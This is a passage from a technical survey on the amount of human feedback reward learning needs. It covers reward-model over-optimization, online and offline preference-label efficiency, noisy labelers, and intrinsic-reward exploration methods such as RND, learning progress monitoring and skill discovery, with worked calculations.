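Aouad and colleagues then measured the curve with a simulated teacher, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models learned from 600 to 300,000 of its labels, and a program used these models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each question. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √ln M (plus a constant) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so for that model the flattening is better established than the exact formula. The number of questions also rose with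 the number of labels, from two to 1,000, so the curve combines the effects of more labels and more varied questions.

The proof assumes that the experimenter chose all the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. It does not cover a procedure in which the policy improves and people then compare its new answers. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### What goes wrong with too few labels

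A reward model trained on few labels makes many errors, including overrating some answers. Training the policy to earn more predicted reward pushes it towards good answers and also towards the overrated ones. At first, true quality rises with predicted reward, but later it levels off or falls while predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

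*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of how the number of labels affects the agent. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human labeler, and smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of its comparisons. The policies trained against these smaller models were then judged by the large model's score, called the true score here. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and the policies hardly improved. Above that number, more comparisons raised the true score, and the policies exploited the reward models' errors less. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true score, but collecting four times as many comparisons clearly improved it.

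For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score followed

**R(d) = d (α − β ln d)**

where d is √K, the square root of the distance from the original model. The coefficient α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization holds it back. The score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1, so training beyond that point does harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also estimated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting labels in k rounds adds β · d · ln k to the final score. Going from one round to two should help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a simulated teacher. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

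The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues also suggests when to stop training. K should grow roughly as ln M, so ten times as many labels justify increasing K by about 2.3. A policy that moves less than this leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and one that moves further risks over-optimization.

### Four ways to spend the same labels

Asghari and colleagues started every run from the same version of Gemma, a Google language model, with 9 billion parameters. The model wrote two answers to each question, and a simulated person chose one. Labels arrived in batches of 64. The four procedures differ in who writes the answers and when training takes place:

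1. **Offline:** The original model writes all the answers. The reward model learns from all the labels, and only then does the policy train.
2. **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the program trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
3. **Online:** After every batch, the program slightly adjusts the existing reward model and policy. The adjusted policy writes the next answers.
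4. **Online with information-directed exploration:** The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the program shows the person the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

The ensemble in the fourth procedure has 100 members instead of the usual three or so, which reduces the standard error of the estimated variance from about 100% to about 14% if the predictions follow a normal distribution. Each member is a small network attached to the same large model, so all 100 together add less than 5% to its size. However, they may share that model's mistakes.

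In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions differed least for the pair of answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label for that pair would have added almost no information. They differed most for "positive" and "Neutral".

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small addition to the signal that trains the policy:

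**signal = P − ½ + ε**

The training signal for each answer is P − 0.5 + ε, where P is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one in its pair and ε is a small positive number called an affirmative nudge. If P is 0.6 for one answer, it is 0.4 for the other, and without ε their signals are +0.1 and −0.1. If ε is 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08. The policy still learns to favour the better answer, but the positive signal is now larger than the negative one. This probably helps because making a poor answer less likely makes all other text more likely, including nonsense. Lowering the learning rate or returning to a version from before the collapse also worked, but gave worse results.

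The simulated person compared each trained policy with the original model on 1,000 new questions. The periodic procedure and both online procedures did much better than the offline one, and information-directed exploration did best. A version that updated the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, did better than the offline procedure but much worse than the online one.

The saving in labels creates a scheduling problem when the labels come from real people instead of a simulated person. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take about 313 batches, and training has to wait for people to label each one. One person would need about two and a half hours per batch. Sixty-four people could finish a batch in a few minutes, but they would all have to be on call for every batch. The offline procedure avoids this problem.

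### The projection of a 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues also projected that their best procedure would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They fitted a curve of this form to each procedure's results:

**w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)**

Here w is the win rate against the original model after n labels, and a is the number of labels at which w passes 50%. The exponent b describes how fast the loss rate, 1 − w, shrinks as n grows. Multiplying n by 10 divides the loss rate by 10^b.

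Let a₁ and b₁ describe the best procedure and a₂ and b₂ the offline one. To match n labels in the best procedure, offline training needs m labels, where

**(m/a₂)^(−b₂) = (n/a₁)^(−b₁)**, and therefore **m = a₂ (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₂)**

Dividing by n gives the gain in label efficiency:

**m/n = C · n^(b₁/b₂ − 1)**

The constant C depends on the fitted values but not on n. The gain grows with the number of labels only because b₁ is larger than b₂. If both curves had the same exponent, the gain would be the same for any number of labels.

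The two reported gains imply that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. When the number of labels rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the gain rises 100-fold, from about 10 to 1,000. The exponent b₁/b₂ − 1 is therefore ln 100 / ln 50, or about 1.2. A calculation that starts from a 10-fold gain at 20,000 labels shows that the projection is very sensitive to the ratio of b₁ to b₂.

| b₁/b₂ | Projected gain at one million labels |
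|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2,400 |

The experiment had 200,000 training questions with one comparison each, so each curve uses at most 200,000 labels. The projection extends the best procedure's curve at least 5-fold and the offline curve about 5,000-fold. Nobody is likely to test the offline projection with human labelers, because a billion comparisons at 2.3 minutes each would take about 19,000 years of full-time work.

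A 1,000-fold gain in label efficiency also doesn't make the agent 1,000 times better. When a curve is nearly flat, even a small improvement in performance takes a huge number of labels. If b₂ were 0.1, for instance, 1,000 times as many labels would only halve the offline policy's losses. If offline training stopped improving the policy altogether, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

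The measured 10-fold gain is much better supported, but it too comes from a single 9-billion-parameter model and a simulated human labeler. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It picked between answers randomly, using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so its choices were noisy. However, the learned reward models use the same formula, and the simulator also graded the final policies. Real labelers differ from one another and get tired, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with them.

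### More practice or more labels

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) gave a policy more than 200,000 questions to practise on while the reward model stayed the same. The predicted reward rose steadily, but scores on mathematics and programming tests soon levelled off. Asghari and colleagues contrast their own result with this finding, which they describe as showing that standard training improves little even with far more preference data, but the extra questions added no human judgement.

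Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions, with each solution labeled correct or incorrect. The models became better at picking correct solutions as the data grew, and adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. The 2024 and 2026 results are therefore consistent, because further training against a fixed reward model soon stops improving the policy, while the online procedures keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes.

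The size of the policy may also matter. Hou and colleagues found that, with the same reward model, the average gain from training fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A 10-fold saving measured on a 9-billion-parameter model may therefore not carry over to the largest models.

The content of a data set can matter more than its size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested reward models trained on four public collections of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. About 10,000 examples were often enough, and 10,000 from one collection, SafeRLHF, worked better than 140,000 from another, HH-RLHF. But other researchers found that accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples, so there is no agreed point at which more data stops helping.

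Results are mixed on when to collect a fixed budget of labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that language models learned more when the early rounds received more of the labels and when the two answers had similar predicted rewards. It counted every label equally toward the budget, though people probably need longer to decide between similar answers. In robot simulations, Lee and colleagues doubled or halved the number of questions at the start while keeping the total the same, and saw no large benefit in most tasks.

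### Teachers who err, skip or watch only the end

Most of these curves assume a teacher whose labels are right, or wrong only in a simple way. B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes simulated teachers that imitate human habits. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another skips a pair if both clips are poor, and a third declares a tie if the clips are nearly equal. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it, so in a clip of 50 steps, the last 10 carry about 65% of the weight.

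*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports how PEBBLE, which gathers varied behaviour before asking for comparisons, performed with several of these teachers. The scores are average returns in two walking tasks, on a scale up to about 1,000.

| Simulated teacher | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 620 |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 |
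| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 |

Ties and skipped pairs did no harm and may have helped. The differences for the four-legged robot could be due to chance, since each score came from only five runs, but Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern for that robot in ten runs. When a teacher must choose between two nearly equal clips, the reward model learns a difference that hardly matters. Letting people answer "no difference" is therefore an easy improvement.

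Wrong labels are more harmful. When 10% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE's score for the two-legged robot fell to 749. The RIME method reduces the damage by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. It ignores labels that look very unlikely and reverses those to which the reward model assigns a probability below 0.1%.

Cheng and colleagues then varied both the error rate and the number of labels. The usual number of labels was 500 for the two-legged robot, 2,000 for the four-legged one and 10,000 for a robot arm that presses a button. The third column below uses the information formula from the first section, which gives 1 − H(p) bits per label at error rate p.

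| Wrong labels | Number of labels | Information, relative to the first row | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Button presses that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Normal | 1.00 | 909 | 484 | 99.9% |
| 20% | Double | 1.05 | 894 | 477 | 93.4% |
| 20% | Normal | 0.52 | 806 | 400 | 92.2% |
| 30% | Double | 0.45 | 741 | 301 | 80.0% |
| 30% | Normal | 0.22 | 493 | 117 | 38.8% |

In all three tasks, performance closely followed the amount of information. Doubling the number of labels almost made up for an increase in errors from 10% to 20%, but not for an increase to 30%, which by this calculation would take about 4.5 times as many labels. Results varied a lot between runs, so the close match is partly luck, but the formula gives a useful first estimate of how many more labels are needed to make up for errors.

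Language models show a similar pattern. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) estimate that 20% to 40% of the labels in typical preference data are wrong. They added errors to simulated labels for summaries and dialogue. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. With 45% of the labels wrong, training still did slightly more good than harm.

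The error rate of real people is hard to define. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn backflips. Their answers disagreed with an expert-written reward formula nearly 40% of the time. If these disagreements had been random errors, 100 labels would have contained about 3 bits of information, yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips. Some of the disagreements were probably reasonable judgements about things the formula left out.

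### One careful label or several quick ones

A project can ask people to spend more time on each label, or it can collect more labels and accept more errors. Suppose a careful comparison takes six minutes and is wrong 10% of the time, while a quick one takes two minutes and is wrong 25% of the time. Three quick judgments of the same pair also take six minutes in total, but if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³).

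| Use of six minutes | Information at most |
|---|---|
| Three quick labels on different pairs | 0.57 bits |
| One careful label | 0.53 bits |
| Three quick labels on one pair, keeping the vote count | 0.45 bits |
| Three quick labels on one pair, keeping only the majority | 0.37 bits |

The majority vote is the worst choice here, because the second and third labels mostly repeat the first. The best choice depends on the error rate. If quick labels were wrong 30% of the time, three of them on different pairs would provide only 0.36 bits, and the careful label would be better.

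*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that, for image classification with a fixed budget and plenty of unlabelled images, labelling many images once works better than labelling fewer images several times, provided the workers are accurate enough. The paper's algorithm estimates each worker's reliability from how often that person disagrees with the trained model, so it doesn't need several people to judge the same image.

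*ActiveLab* (2023) found more value in repeated labels. In tests with simulated annotators and data from a robot's sensors, getting a second label for some examples appeared essential once more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Neither study involved reinforcement learning, but preference data for language models have an error rate of about 20% or more. A sensible compromise is to have several people label a small sample, measure how often they disagree, and use that to decide whether the rest needs repeated labels.

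Repeated labels remove only errors that people make independently. If three hurried labelers all favour summaries that copy whole sentences, a majority vote will preserve the mistake, and the reward model will learn it with more confidence.

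## Intrinsic rewards and how they work without a person

At the start of training, an agent moves more or less at random, and a person who watches it or compares its clips has almost nothing to judge. Many researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, a number that the agent computes from its own experience, such as how often it has been in a situation or how badly it predicted what would happen next. If there is also a task reward, the program usually adds the two:

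**r = rᴱ + β · rᴵ**

Here rᴱ is the task reward (E for extrinsic), rᴵ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

### A corridor of 20 moves

An agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 20 moves from a goal at the other end. At the closed end it can only step right. Everywhere else it steps left or right with equal probability. Getting from the first cell to the second takes one move. Getting from the second to the third takes three on average, because the agent steps back half the time. The average is five moves for the next cell, seven for the one after that, and so on. The first 20 odd numbers add up to 400, so the agent needs 400 moves on average to reach the goal.

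Another agent steps into an unvisited cell whenever it can. The only unvisited neighbour is always on its right, so it reaches the goal after 20 moves. Suppose a person takes one second to label each move by whether the agent has reached the goal.

| | Random agent | Agent that prefers unvisited cells |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 400 | 20 |
| Labels that mean "not there yet" | 399 | 19 |
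| Labeling time | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Labeling time if the corridor is 200 moves long | 11 hours | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The 19 negative labels rule out 19 cells, while about 380 of the random agent's 399 negative labels are for cells the person has already judged. A trainer who knew where the goal was could praise every step to the right, as in TAMER, but would have to be present from the start.

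Real tasks can be much worse. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player first has to fetch a key. A random agent does so only once every few hundred thousand steps, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). 300,000 steps would fill 12,000 clips of the length that Ibarz and colleagues used. A person could spend almost seven hours comparing these clips in pairs and see the agent fetch the key in only one pair. This helps explain why comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress in the game.

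### From curiosity in children to a formula

The idea of intrinsic reward comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes agents from 1990 whose reward was proportional to their prediction errors. In 1991 he changed the reward to the expected improvement in those predictions. He explains why with an example in which each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box contains random noise. An agent rewarded for improvement learns to open red boxes, because it can't get better at predicting noise.

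Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), tested a related reward in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and blocks that turned music on and off. When the light or sound changed, the agent received

**rᴵ = τ (1 − P)**

where P is the probability that the agent's model had given to this event, and τ is a constant. The first time the light went on, the reward was close to τ. Once the model predicted the event with 90% probability, it was only 0.1 τ, and the agent turned to other events. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was on, which took a sequence of 14 actions. The agent learned to work the light and the music first, and then needed few attempts to learn the rest. The designers had decided in advance that changes in light and sound were interesting, so the reward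 still depended on a human choice, though they made it only once.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), defined an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on the mathematical structure of signals, not on what they mean. They sorted these rewards into three classes. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent predicts events, and competence-based rewards on how well it reaches goals it sets for itself. Morphological rewards depend on relations between signals at one moment, such as whether a sound and a movement coincide.

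### Counting visits

The simplest formula rewards the agent for being in a situation it has rarely been in:

**rᴵ = 1 / √n(s)**

The program needs only a table of n(s), the number of times the agent has been in each state s. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

This works in a corridor but not with camera images, because hardly any two images are identical and nearly every count stays at 1. A pseudo-count replaces the table with a model that assigns a probability to each image. If training the model once more on an image raises its probability a lot, the image was unfamiliar, and the program gives it a low count. In 2016, an agent using pseudo-counts explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

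### Rewarding wrong predictions

Prediction error also works with images. One network, φ, turns each image into a short list of numbers, and another, f, predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action. The reward is the squared error:

**rᴵ = ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²**

The error is usually large in situations from which f has had little experience, and it shrinks as the agent returns to them.

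Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They measured the game score but never showed it to the agents. Like Christiano and colleagues, they hid the end of each game, because in games such as *Breakout* an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

The choice of φ mattered. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, perhaps because irrelevant details dominated the errors. The agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when φ was trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two images, and in 70% when φ was random and fixed.

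An agent that seeks prediction errors scores points in *Breakout*, because every brick the ball destroys makes the wall more irregular and harder to predict. It also avoids losing, because a new game starts with the familiar wall. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, agents trained on prediction error did worse than random agents.

The same study tested the prediction-error reward in a nine-room maze with a task reward only at the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With prediction error added, they typically learned to reach it every time. They needed no labels for partial progress, but someone still had to program a check for the goal.

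### Why random noise attracts the agent

Prediction errors do not always shrink with practice. If a coin toss counts as 0 or 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. An agent that tosses the coin forever receives a reward of 0.25 per step without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows static or random pictures.

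Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and let the agent change the channel. Training slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Randomness in a game can have the same effect as the television. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments of 2018, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in after the next step. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

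The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty as telling apart two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, so more experience reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and never goes away. Prediction error mixes the two.

### Random network distillation and *Montezuma's Revenge*

Random network distillation, or RND, gives the agent a prediction problem whose answer involves no chance:

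1. The program creates a target network f with random weights and never changes it.
2. It trains a second network, f̂, to reproduce the target's output for the images the agent has seen.
3. The reward for a new image x is the remaining error, **rᴵ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²**.

The target's output for a given image is always the same, so f̂ can learn to predict it after enough similar images. The output has no meaning, and RND uses only the prediction error, which measures how unfamiliar the image is. Since RND doesn't predict the next image, the agent gets no extra reward for being unable to tell which side of a doorway it will end up on.

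In 2018, Burda and colleagues compared this reward with prediction error and with the game score alone. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Training signal | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Venture* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Game score and prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Game score and RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
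| Average human player | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

Even without the game's score as a reward, agents trained on RND found more than half of the 24 rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one found 21. They also picked up keys, since these opened doors to new rooms. But once an interaction was familiar, repeating it brought little reward, so their scores were erratic.

Without the score, the agent explored better when the intrinsic return continued past "game over". If the return stops there, a risky jump towards an unknown room can end all future intrinsic reward, so the agent becomes too cautious. The task return does have to stop, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this. Burda and colleagues therefore trained the network to estimate the two returns separately and added the estimates.

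RND didn't solve the game's planning problem. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. The last two doors are next to each other on the way to the final room, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and save two keys for the last ones. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, but the benefit of saving a key comes much later. The RND agents completed the level only occasionally.

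### Rewarding improvement instead of error

An agent can avoid noise if its reward depends on how much its predictions improve. To measure the improvement, the program has to compare the old and new versions of the model on the same situation. If it only compares recent errors with earlier ones, it can reward the agent for moving to something more predictable. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that first watches a leaf in the wind and then stares at a white wall. Its errors drop sharply because the wall is easier to predict, though the robot has learned nothing.

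Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this with a method called learning progress monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation. A second network, g, predicts how large the error of the first one would have been before its latest update. The reward is

**rᴵ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − ln(current error)**

where g predicts the logarithm of the earlier error. Suppose the agent is learning how a door opens, and an update has reduced the expected squared error from 0.4 to 0.1. The reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 = 1.39. For a television with an error of 0.9 before and after the update, it is 0. A reward based on prediction error alone would be 0.1 for the door and 0.9 for the television.

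Hou and colleagues tested several rewards on a continuous-control version of the car task from the TAMER experiments. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
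|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states in the same attempt | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise took prediction error from nearly the best reward to the worst. RND also did worse with noise, probably because each new set of random numbers was unfamiliar. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be due to chance, since each average comes from five runs and LPM's results varied widely.

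In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM reached the most places under both kinds of noise: 1,434 under one and 1,340 under the other. Without noise, the distance-based reward did slightly better than LPM. LPM also reached a substantial score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million in the same tests.

### Spreading out over many states

Another approach is to reward the agent for spreading its visits as evenly as possible, which means maximizing the entropy of the states it visits. Computing this entropy directly would require the probability of every state. A common shortcut uses distances:

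**rᴵ = (1/k) Σ ln ‖h − hᵢ‖**

Here h is a list of numbers describing the new state, and h₁ to h_k describe the k most similar stored states. If the three nearest are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the reward is about 0.69. If later visits halve all three distances, it falls to 0. The reward is therefore computed from past states and is high where those states are sparse.

The formula relies on distances that reflect real differences. Random pictures are all far from one another, so rewarding distance can also reward noise. In one test by Hou and colleagues, a distance-based reward stayed higher for random image changes than for predictable ones throughout training.

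The size of the space to be explored is a more basic obstacle. A robot with ten joints and ten distinguishable positions per joint has 10 billion postures. Trying each one once, at ten postures a second, would take about 32 years, even ignoring any objects around the robot. No formula can make complete coverage of such a space practical. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports that entropy-based exploration struggles in large spaces such as images.

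### Learning skills that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery trains one policy to behave in several different ways. Before each attempt, the program draws a label z, and the policy receives it together with the observations. A classifier q then tries to work out the label from the states the agent reaches. The aim is to maximize the mutual information between states and labels, which is the average amount a state reveals about the label:

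**I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)**

H(z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(z | s) is the uncertainty left after seeing a state. For a single step, the reward is

**rᴵ = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)**

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, the reward is 0 if the classifier can only guess. If it gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.125) = 1.86, and the highest possible value is 2.08.

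A robot can reach this maximum by standing still in eight slightly different postures. The skills are easy to tell apart but useless, and once the classifier is certain, the agent gains nothing by moving further. *COLLIE* (2026) and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) both describe this weakness of mutual information. Newer methods reward distance as well. In one of them, z is a direction, and the reward is

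**rᴵ = (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z**

This is largest when the agent changes its state a lot in the direction of z, so standing still earns nothing.

Researchers have also applied skill discovery to language models. *UpSkill* (2026) uses mutual information to make a model's answers to the same question differ according to a label, which helps when only one of several attempts has to be right. It does this while training the model with automatic checks of its answers. Other methods, which have a different purpose, use a language model's own confidence as its reward.

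### Training first and receiving the task later

Researchers often compare these methods on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB). The agent first trains without a task reward. It then receives new tasks, such as moving a simulated robot in a particular way, and the experimenters measure how well and how quickly it adapts. Xie and colleagues cite the benchmark's 2021 results as evidence that training on intrinsic rewards first can speed up adaptation.

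*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes contrastive skill discovery as the state of the art on URLB. This approach rewrites the mutual information as H(s) − H(s | z). The first term, computed with the nearest-neighbour formula, rewards the agent for covering many states overall, and the second rewards it for making the states within each skill predictable. The two terms compensate for each other's weaknesses, since coverage alone gives no reusable skills and distinguishable skills may cover few states.

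Their own method also uses labels from a simulated teacher that mark behaviour as relevant or irrelevant. It outperformed the methods without labels across the benchmark's tasks, whether the agents received no further training, a little, or more. Labels can therefore still improve on current methods for varied exploration, even with standard simulated robots.

### Varied experience that reveals nothing

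An agent can maximize its intrinsic reward and still miss the most useful information available. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this with a machine whose alarm may ring once or never. The agent first chooses one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then goes dark. In play mode, the display keeps reacting to button presses with random colours and digits, but the agent doesn't get the answer. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

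Inspection is the better choice, because the agent already knows the display's rule and could imitate its output with random numbers. In play mode, the agent can't tell whether the alarm will ring later, however long it stays silent. But agents that maximize either a visit-count bonus over a long enough period or a reward for surprising observations always choose play mode. In similar small examples, maximizing state entropy makes the agent go to an uninformative random state and stay there. Maximizing skill diversity makes it look up the useful fact at most half the time.

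Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose 16 possibilities are equally likely, and the reward is the total size of the changes in their probabilities. If one action reveals the truth at once, the true possibility gains 15/16 and the others lose 15/16 in total, so the reward is 1.875. Another action reveals three yes-or-no facts one after another and leaves two equally likely possibilities. Each fact changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so the reward is 3, even though the agent learns less than it would from the first action.

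Information gain ranks these actions correctly, with 4 bits against 3. Viteri and colleagues prove that the total information gain always favours better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially considers each of them possible. But a program has to track the probability of every possible world, which takes too much computation with images. LPM is an attempt at a substitute that needs less computation. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that LPM's reward is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information.

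### Novelty that runs out or lasts too long

Most intrinsic rewards fade as the agent learns. This lets the agent concentrate on the task, but it may also leave the agent little time to learn from the rewards. For example, an agent may have to pass through an unfamiliar room to reach the rooms behind it. If the room's novelty fades before the policy has learned to get there reliably, the agent may stop going and never see the rest. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* at once, they trained the RND predictor on only part of the extra images so that the reward would not fade faster.

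An intrinsic reward that lasts can also cause the positive circuits problem, with the agent repeating a loop to collect reward from noise instead of praise. With γ = 0.99, a noisy loop that gives a weighted intrinsic reward of 0.02 per step is worth 2, so the agent prefers it to a goal with a task reward of 1. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a lasting bonus can bias the final policy in this way, and describes reducing the bonus's weight β over time.

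Researchers choose the intrinsic reward's weight by trial and error. They often scale or clip the reward to keep training stable, but *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the reward helps with the task. The program can only tell by comparing it with some task reward.

### Dangerous situations are often unfamiliar

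Once the RND agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed unfamiliar to the agents because they are hard to reach and survive. A robot that explores for novelty may fall over or break things for the same reason.

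If exploration causes damage in a simulator, the agent only has to try again. With a physical robot, someone has to repair the damage and put things back, which uses up the human time that the intrinsic reward was meant to save. Developers can restrict exploration with safety rules, demonstrations or videos of acceptable behaviour, but people have to prepare these first.

### Why novelty often matches the score

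An intrinsic reward can give the agent varied experience or a set of skills, but it contains no information about which outcomes people want. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, the reward formula does not depend on what signals mean, so a full cup and a spilled one earn the same reward if they are equally unfamiliar.

Burda and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with prediction error as its only reward, and it learned something like walking. The standard task reward measures progress along a track, but the robot was free to walk in any direction, so that reward was a poor measure of what it had learned. Someone who wanted it to walk forwards would still have had to specify that direction.

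Agents that look for novelty score well in Atari games partly because of how people designed the games. Designers put new scenes and harder levels behind the obstacles they want players to overcome, so looking for novelty often leads an agent to do what the designer intended. Kitchens and offices are not designed this way, and the quickest way for a household robot to find something new may be to empty every drawer onto the floor.

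### What the saved labels cost in steps

The main RND experiments used 1.97 billion game frames per run. The agent chose an action every four frames, so each run had about 490 million steps, almost ten times the 50 million in the Atari experiments with human comparisons. At normal speed, a run would take about 9,100 hours of play. With eight times as much experience, the agent's average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose by about a quarter, to 10,070.

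At the computing price per step that Christiano and colleagues reported, an RND run would cost about $250, not counting the extra networks. Their 5,000 labels cost $36 at the minimum wage and would cost $450 at $90 an hour. Exploration on this scale would therefore be an expensive replacement for cheap labels, but could be worthwhile if experts had to do the labeling. This comparison favors RND, because its agents also received the game score, whereas the labels had to convey what the agent should do.

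The balance changes again with a physical robot. At ten actions a second, even the 20 million steps that LPM needed in *Montezuma's Revenge* would take 23 days of continuous operation. An operator who had to stand by throughout would spend about 560 hours, more than 100 times as long as it took to give the 5,000 Atari labels.

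## Combining intrinsic rewards with a small number of human labels

Researchers often combine intrinsic rewards with human comparisons. The agent learns a range of behaviors from the intrinsic reward, and a person then says which are worth keeping.

Suppose a person compares two clips of an untrained robot twitching aimlessly and picks the wrong one 40% of the time. By the information formula from the first section, each answer carries at most 0.03 bits. Once the robot can roll, crawl and stand up, the same person might be wrong only 5% of the time. Each answer would then carry up to 0.71 bits, about 25 times as much.

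### PEBBLE, step by step

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, introduced the method on which much later work builds. It trains a simulated robot in five steps:

1. **Exploration.** For 10,000 steps, the robot receives only an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from those it has stored, a version of the nearest-neighbour formula in the previous section.
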